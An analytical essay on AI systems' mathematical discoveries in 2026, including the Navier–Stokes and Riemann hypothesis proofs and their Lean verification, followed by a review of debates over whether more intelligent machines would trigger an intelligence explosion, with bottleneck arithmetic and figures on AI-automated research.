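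The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a solution in which a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit, while the force pushing the fluid stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite.

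Mathematicians had chosen the Navier–Stokes problem long before. OpenAI's staff took it up on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven prize problems. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect the most useful findings and share them. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

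If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, their combined work would have taken one agent about a hundred years. The set-up closely resembles Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups, which outperformed fully connected ones. The result is therefore hard to use as evidence of what one very intelligent mind can do, because 10,000 agents exchanging 2.7 million messages look more like a collective brain, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a single agent working for longer.

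People also supplied much of the method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to stack infinitely many smooth flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but the force that drove it was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their work. A rival effort also relied heavily on it. That effort was by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several AI models to solve a version of the problem for fluids without friction.

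### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula proved in 1896 gives roughly how many to expect. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to the points where a certain function equals zero, and guessed that all the important ones lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes differs from the formula's estimate by as little as possible.

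Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, by his own account, Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

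This is the clearest case so far of a machine producing the main part of a solution, because the person directing it could not yet explain what it had done. However, most of the evidence about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

### What a formal check settles

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow by the rules of logic. The kernel applies those rules literally and has little in common with a language model, so using it to check another program's work isn't circular. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the versions are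 unlikely to share a bug.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two tools also confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. People still have to do this because Lean can't check whether code means what mathematicians intend. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on both versions and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

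The Navier–Stokes solution also passed Lean's check, but a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, Lean has checked only the one in code. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Two days after they posted it, nobody outside their team had checked it, and they had not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

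On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, its largest release. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious.

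Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI says its model also failed to solve thousands of problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish those too, since readers can't tell much about how often the model succeeds from a list of successes.

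The manuscripts nevertheless contain the best candidates for problems that a machine chose. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

### Would people have found these results anyway?

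Somebody would probably have solved the Navier–Stokes problem fairly soon. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Martin Hairer as saying that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Alpöge and Buckmaster were close behind, but they also used AI heavily, so their progress doesn't show how long people would have needed without it.

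In October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but had not solved the other half, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts. In November five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

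The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." If he is right, the proof required many years of expert labour but no new kind of mind. Three decades later, however, nobody had finished Balaban's programme.

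The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to dismiss in this way. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though the blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he said it was far from ready. If his argument works, people were much closer to a proof of their own than anyone thought.

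If people were about to make the same discovery, a machine may deserve less credit for speeding it up, but it still made the discovery. Leibniz would have published calculus without Newton, yet people still credit Newton with inventing it. Whether people would have found a solution anyway affects how much difference the machine made to the world, but it doesn't change who generated the solution.

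### Where checking is harder

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answer. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The group's account means that people had chosen the subject and done much of the work, and might well have finished it themselves, although it doesn't rule out a contribution from Claude. When a discovery is unpublished, it is very hard for outsiders to tell which ideas came from the person and which came from the machine.

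In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and companies have released stronger models since. An agent writing a program or a Lean proof can correct itself thousands of times without help, because it can check whether the program runs or the proof passes. Deciding whether a study answers a question worth asking takes judgement.

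### What people have learned from machines

A discovery counts as progress only if the gain lasts, so it matters whether machine discoveries become part of human culture. Mathematicians have learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's worry that AI companies produce answers without insight and rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries.

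The Riemann proof has at least one immediate use: many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and those theorems are now secure. Mathematicians will take longer to absorb the method. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, with help from three AI systems, that reduces the proof to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. In Mokyr's terms, the result has a narrow epistemic base, since people can rely on it but can't yet adapt the ideas behind it.

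The game of Go shows what can happen when people have more time. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that the quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose quickly. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier new moves. The researchers judged quality with a Go program, so playing more like a program counted as playing better, but such programs do beat every professional.

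People have also learned from one machine how to beat another. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and it found a way of surrounding stones that KataGo did not detect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the ideas behind a machine's moves, which is harder than copying them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the researchers looked inside it for patterns that affected its choices but were rare in human games. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and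 tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the study had so few players and no control group.

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues have run two experiments on whether such ideas last. In both, people arranged in chains looked for the most rewarding path through a network, where the best paths involved accepting losses early on. In *Hybrid Social Learning in Human–Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (2022), an algorithm in the chain helped the people immediately after it, but those further along went back to avoiding early losses and the gain disappeared. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), the machine's strategy survived down the chain. People rarely found this strategy alone, but they could learn it, and it clearly brought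 higher rewards. A machine's discovery, like a toolmaker's, thus seems to last only if other people can copy it and see that it works, and a 17-million-line proof is hard to copy.

### Whose intelligence was it?

One reply is that language models learned from human writing, so their discoveries are products of human intelligence, much as a telescope extends human eyesight. Claude could not have proved anything about prime numbers without centuries of mathematics to train on.

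But the same is true of Alpöge, and of every inventor. The Wrights started from published figures, and Jenner from what dairy workers believed. If credit passed back to the people an inventor learned from, no individual would deserve any, and we couldn't say that the Wrights invented the aeroplane. Few people credit natural selection with calculus because it built human brains, so building the machines doesn't entitle people to the credit for the machines' advances either.

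A better version of the reply starts from the fact that humans built up their knowledge from almost nothing, whereas language models received it ready-made. No one has shown that a population of language models could have started it. AlphaZero is a partial exception, because it used no human games and still found ideas that were new to grandmasters. But people had given it the rules of chess, and chess, unlike farming or medicine, offers unlimited practice with a definite result at the end of each game.

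It also matters what a model learned. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool, throughout the project. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that data derived from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. We would give a mathematician full credit for solving a problem after years of reading textbooks, but if she had read a rival's unpublished drafts, we would want to know what was in them. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, no formal check can settle where the ideas came from.

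All these advances still required human brains, since people wrote the mathematics, built the machines and chose nearly all the problems. But if "produced" means generating the solution, Yudkowsky's 2007 claim is no longer true, and after the Riemann proof the exceptions are hard to call small. The exceptions are all technical, though. People may now ask a language model to help draft a law, but in none of these cases did a machine design an institution that a society adopted.

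## Would a new kind of intelligence produce the next leap?

Machines have begun to solve problems that people could not, but this hasn't yet changed the pace of progress elsewhere. Even if intelligence produced past progress, the 2007 forecast also depends on the claim that a more intelligent kind of mind would bring a change as large as farming or industry. Nobody has seen that happen, so people have mostly argued from human history, and they disagree about which part of it matters.

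### Brains or civilisation?

*The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in the body, language, books and tools. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had less to draw on, growing up with no writing and one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet adds that if brains were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would have extreme power over their circumstances, and they generally don't. He concludes that civilisation as a whole might eventually build a superhuman AI, but that this AI, working alone, would be no more able than a person to build a better one.

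In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with tools and other technology.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. He repeatedly asked why Chollet's arguments would not also rule out human beings. Chimpanzees also have bodies, companions and an environment, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees.

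In 1931 the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. So human surroundings are not enough to give a chimpanzee human abilities, and a difference in brains can matter enormously. Chollet could accept this, however. Gua may have mainly lacked the ability to absorb a culture, and a species that already has this ability might gain much less from a further improvement to its brain.

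Yudkowsky also denied that the most gifted people show the limits of intelligence, because all humans have the same basic kind of brain. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), and that person's children would usually not inherit the full set. Natural selection could hardly build an ability that appeared so rarely, so Einstein is very unlikely to have had a whole mental faculty that other people lack. This is a good reason not to treat Einstein's intelligence as the upper limit, but also a reason not to extrapolate from human evidence to much greater intelligence. Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later citations, but nobody knows whether the trend would continue far outside the human range.

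### What a game can show

Yudkowsky's best example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), a Go program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. People had been accumulating knowledge of Go for more than two thousand years. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science.

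AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can go far beyond what a civilisation has achieved by long effort. It also shows that inherited knowledge can be unnecessary, at least in one field. It learned in only three days, but played 4.9 million games in that time. At two hours a game, one person would need about 1,100 years without sleep to play that many. AlphaGo Zero could play so fast because the rules of Go are exact, so a game inside a computer is a real game of Go.

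Simulated patients can't fully replace real ones, and if each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were a six-month medical trial, running them 10,000 at a time would take 245 years. Yudkowsky answers that a learner needs some experience of the world, but not necessarily a lot. He may be right, since people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for his claim. The program is a much better guide to fields where a computer can check each attempt quickly, such as programming and formal mathematics, where machines have since done best.

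He also cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from four strong young players. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains don't combine very efficiently. But voting is a poor way to combine them, and Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's games. The match compared two ways of using an inherited culture, so it can't show what a brain could do without one.

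### A gain that happens once

Some forecasters expect AI to leap because humans did. They think evolution improved brains slowly for millions of years, and then human abilities grew rapidly within a few thousand generations. Nate Soares called the equivalent moment for AI a "sharp left turn". Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap came from a source of gains that AI developers have already used up.

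Most of what an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned, and Pope estimates how much difference this could make. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes

2 × 630 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

in a generation of 20 years. Evolution makes one adjustment in that time, by changing which genes are common. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

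On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the sudden change came from removing a single obstacle. AI has no comparable obstacle to remove. Developers already put most of their computing power into one large model, which starts by absorbing much of what humans have written, rather than training billions of short-lived systems and throwing away what they learn. Pope therefore sees no untapped gain that could make AI a billion times more effective overnight.

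Pope's arithmetic is only illustrative, because an adjustment in a brain is very different from a generation of natural selection, and the figure of one ten-thousandth is a guess. The structure of his argument is more persuasive than the numbers. He also grants that AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, though he expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap.

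In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit replied that Pope was too sure of the cause. Animals pass on a great deal outside their genes, through teaching, chemical signals, helpful microbes and structures such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit found it suspicious that evolution had left most of the gain from passing on learning untouched for so long if it was so easy to get.

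He suggested that culture may have been a second kind of evolution. Once each idea spread to more than one new person on average, ideas could multiply and compete across many brains at once, and this search led to fire, symbolic language and trade. In that case, the decisive step could have been small and specific. Kulveit imagines a world in which an ancestor can cast a useful spell by reciting exactly the right 128 bits of information. Such creatures might have been well able to learn from their parents for ages, and still have changed suddenly when someone found the right string.

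Mirror neurons are weak support for this, because the macaques in which researchers discovered them imitate very little. Apes also did badly at copying demonstrated solutions in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues. Kulveit's point about evidence is harder to answer. Humans have lived with culture for some ten thousand generations, and it has reshaped them, so our talent for learning from others may be a result of culture rather than its cause, just as the harmlessness of chihuahuas is a result of domestication. He also distrusts confident claims in the other direction. If the cause of the human leap is this uncertain, the leap is poor evidence either way about whether AI will have one.

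Kulveit also doubted that AI already had the human advantage. If a user explained something new to GPT-4, it remembered none of it in the next conversation, much like Pope's animals, whose learning dies with them. Developers have since given many AI agents files and notes that outlast a conversation, but keeping notes is not the same as learning a skill. If a model could keep what it learned from millions of users every day, that would look rather like the gain Pope thinks has already been used up.

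### Better brains or better sharing?

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts over what caused past leaps. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself extremely quickly.) Yudkowsky divided history by what was doing the inventing. Natural selection produced brains, and people then built tools, sciences and cities, but none of these inventions redesigned the brain. Writing and science changed how people used their brains, which he considered a much shallower effect. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would be the first inventor that could redesign and improve its own ability to invent.

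He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 further splits, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they stopped it. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

Hanson objected that the theory's apparent predictions about the past were wrong. If changes to the inventor matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than anything since, with writing and science having the next-largest effects. But by his estimates the economy's doubling time fell about 250-fold with farming and about 140-fold with industry, and he thought the earlier speed-up with the first humans was of similar size. Writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and little of what they wrote helped farmers. Scientific thinking had also appeared in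 many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to predict growth rates. Farming mattered to him because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next change to the inventor to cause an acceleration if earlier changes had not coincided with one. Yudkowsky's best answer is that history contains no example of the change he has in mind, since nobody has yet redesigned a brain. Hanson's evidence then doesn't count against the forecast, but the past also gives the forecast less support.

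Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned for his team to keep using its tools to make better tools. Hanson thought this came as close as anyone had to a small group improving itself, yet the team never pulled far ahead and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In his view, good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he takes the same view of innovation in general, which he thinks consists mostly of many little things. Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison, because he thought a mouse was nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex. He was right that Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains, so the project is a fair test of a loop in which tools improve tools, but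 not of one in which the inventor's brain improves too.

In a later post, *A History Of Foom*, Hanson put his alternative more simply, saying that each leap came from a better way to share innovations. The first humans could copy one another's behaviour reliably. Farmers traded seeds and animals over long distances, and a good seed contained its improvement, so the buyer didn't have to learn much. At the start of the industrial revolution, farmers tested methods and reported the results through societies and journals. Three leaps are very few to generalise from, and long-distance trade is only one of several explanations for the success of farming.

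Hanson's pattern still allows for another leap. In the same post, he suggests that computer copies of human brains would make mental innovations easier to share, because people could copy a whole trained mind instead of having one mind teach another.

### One mind or a society?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend Hanson's side of the argument to current AI. All three work with a research team at Google. They claim that each previous "intelligence explosion" created a larger social unit that could think, and that none upgraded individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the economy, so in a practical sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to interact, and intelligence to grow like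 a city.

As evidence that intelligence is social, Evans and colleagues point to the way some AI models reason. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer, often produce something like a conversation in which different voices question and correct one another. They report that such exchanges became more common when developers rewarded a model only for correct answers, and that encouraging them improved accuracy on hard problems. This is good evidence that arguing helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that intelligence is social, because one model wrote all the voices, much as a person can argue with herself. If a debate inside a single mind counts as a society, the theory no longer conflicts with the idea of one very intelligent machine.

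Their history is also too simple. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not the difficulty of the habitat. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues, in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than sociality did.

In an earlier paper, *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Evans, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi argued that people should not think of large models as intelligent agents. Like print, markets and bureaucracies, a language model lets people use information that others have gathered, in this case by summarising and recombining what humans have written.

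The comparison explains a lot about how models learn, and it allows that they could still have a large effect, since the printing press helped to transform Europe without any intelligence. But it fits recent work less well. A library gives readers access to what people have already written, whereas Claude supplied steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that its user could not yet explain. By 2026 Evans himself was writing about AI agents as participants in a society.

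### What if machines don't need culture as we know it?

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths argues that three limits shape human minds: we live for only a few decades, each of us has only one brain's worth of computing power, and we can communicate only slowly, through speech, gestures and writing. Teaching, language and culture help us get round these limits, which machines need not share. A computer can learn from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and its owners can add processors and copy everything it has learned to another machine.

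Machines might therefore have an even larger advantage if human progress depended on a collective brain than if it depended on individual genius. Henrich's model of lost skills gives a rough idea of the size of that advantage. If the average copy of the best person's skill were as good as the original, *N* learners would improve by *b* ln *N* per generation, where *b* measures how widely their attempts vary. For people learning a hard skill (*a*/*b* = 7, where *a* is the average loss in copying), the loss cancels much or all of that gain.

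| Learners | Human copying, hard skill | No average loss in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8*b* | +4.6*b* |
| 10,000 | +2.8*b* | +9.2*b* |

A hundred perfect copiers would therefore improve faster than 10,000 people, even if none of them were more intelligent than a person. Each generation of copiers might also take days rather than the decades a human generation takes.

Carl Shulman described the economic consequences of copying minds in a guest post in the debate with Hanson. If a million workers each need a thousand hours to learn a new programming language, training them takes a billion hours. If the workers are copies of one mind, it takes a thousand, because one copy can study and then be copied to replace the others. Competition would then favour whichever mind was slightly more productive, and copies of that mind could take over a whole occupation at once.

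But copies tend to think alike, and Henrich's population improves because its members try different things. Suppose that three quarters of the variance between attempts comes from something all the copies share, such as a mistaken belief. The standard deviation among the copies then falls by half (√0.25 = 0.5), and so does the lead of the best one. The 10,000 copies would improve by 4.6*b* instead of 9.2*b*, no faster than a hundred independent ones.

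Liwei Jiang and colleagues found evidence of this problem in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Given open-ended requests, a single language model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers. People can try to restore variety by giving agents different instructions and limiting contact between groups, as OpenAI did with the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

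The forecast may depend less on whether the next leap comes from one mind or many than Chollet and Evans and colleagues suggest. Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI reply that he didn't care whether a computing system was a hundred agents or one, as long as it behaved from the outside as if it were pursuing goals coherently. It is uncertain whether a population of agents would behave that way. Human societies are much better than individuals at building aircraft, but they often fail to act on what their members know. Evans and colleagues argue that AI agents will need institutions too, with defined roles like those of a judge or an attorney. Human institutions took centuries to develop, and no one knows how quickly agents could develop theirs.

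### The slowest steps

Even a society of brilliant machines would have to wait for cells to grow and wait weeks for concrete to reach full strength. Chollet argued that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will become bottlenecks that limit the whole process, however fast the rest becomes.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *s* of the time spent on a project goes on steps that machines can speed up, and that they make those steps *k* times faster. The other steps still take 1 − *s* of the original time, while the faster ones take *s*/*k*. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

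1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If machines do 80% of research a hundred times faster and the other 20% doesn't speed up, research as a whole goes only 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8 times faster.

| Share of time sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
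| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, making them even faster adds very little unless they also take over more of the work. In the 80% row, going from a hundredfold speed-up to an instant result raises the total only from 4.8 to 5.

Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist. In his reply to Chollet, he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers did not, and guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. By the formula, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time in AI research for that to happen. If it took up 80%, progress would speed up fivefold. So the two men's disagreement about bottlenecks is partly about how researchers and their computers spend their time, which could be measured.

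The formula assumes that the project always needs the same steps, but an intelligent researcher may find a way to skip some. Suppose a company usually has to test ten drugs, one after another, to find one that works. If better predictions lead it to the right drug on the second trial, it finishes in a fifth of the time, even though each trial takes as long as before. Yudkowsky emphasised this kind of workaround. The world economy, for example, didn't stop growing when it ran short of some resource, because people found substitutes. He also imagined an AI that could design proteins to fold into any shape it wanted, and so build its own biological machinery without depending on human industry.

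Events since 2017 have partly tested that last idea. Researchers now use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does, and to design new ones. But scientists still have to make the proteins and see what they do, and a promising drug still needs years of trials in people. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that AlphaFold is a specialised tool, not the general intelligence he was describing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little extra intelligence helps with a task and what else limits it. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks machines could find ways around some of these over time. For biology, he guesses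 that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take 50 to 100. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the remaining slow steps take up no more than a tenth of the original time. Amodei's company sells AI, but his forecast is much more modest than an unlimited explosion.

Charles Jones compares an economy's production to a chain with weak links. He, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose an activity accounts for 2% of an economy's costs, and nothing can replace the other 98%. Making that activity free would raise output by only about 2% (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). The gain would be larger if people could use more of the cheap activity in place of expensive ones, as they did when they replaced letters and travel with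 phone calls.

Adoption may be slower still. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate processes, and that the last often takes decades. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor, and gained little. The big gains came when owners redesigned their factories around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

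New firms could avoid some of this delay by organising around AI from the start, and software spreads much faster than motors did. But hospitals and courts can't be replaced so easily, and people have good reasons to be careful with them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for these institutions than for AI companies, which build the technology, use it and can adopt a better version the same day.

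### Is AI research speeding up?

AI companies are therefore the best place to look for an early sign of an intelligence explosion. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

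That is a very large change in six months, but the share of work doesn't measure how fast research goes. If the 26% had taken 26% of the staff's time and Claude now did it instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be lower if people spent a long time checking the results, or higher if Claude also helped with the rest. Some of the work might be extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat them with caution.

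Early figures would look modest even if an explosion were coming. Raising the share of work done instantly from 26% to 50% would increase the possible speed-up only from 1.35-fold to 2-fold, whereas going from 90% to 99% would increase it from 10-fold to 100-fold. Most of the gain comes when machines take over the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest to automate.

Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* cites an example from the technology writer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips give them more powerful computers for the next design. This loop produced decades of steady growth but no explosion, and it required ever more researchers.

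Jones's equation (growth rate = researchers / *A*^β) shows what would decide the matter. Suppose that machines do all AI research, so that *A* is the efficiency of AI software and β measures how quickly improvements to it get harder to find. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to

*A* / *A*^β = *A*^(1 − β)

Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if β is below 1, but progress slows if β is above 1, even though machines do all the work. The result also depends on experiments, which need their own chips. The last column of the table assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally and that the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, so effective research effort grows only with the square root of *A*.

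| β | Growth rate after *A* rises 16-fold | The same, if experiments are limited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.2 times the original | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | unchanged |
| 1 | unchanged | one quarter |
| 3 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 |

Jones's estimate of about 0.2 for computer chips implies an explosion in both columns, while his estimate of about 3 for the American economy implies one in neither. AI software could be anywhere in between. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried to measure the equivalent quantity for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their estimates fell on both sides of the dividing line, with wide margins of error, partly because nobody has good records of how much research went into each improvement. The last column may be too pessimistic, since better software can get more information out of each experiment.
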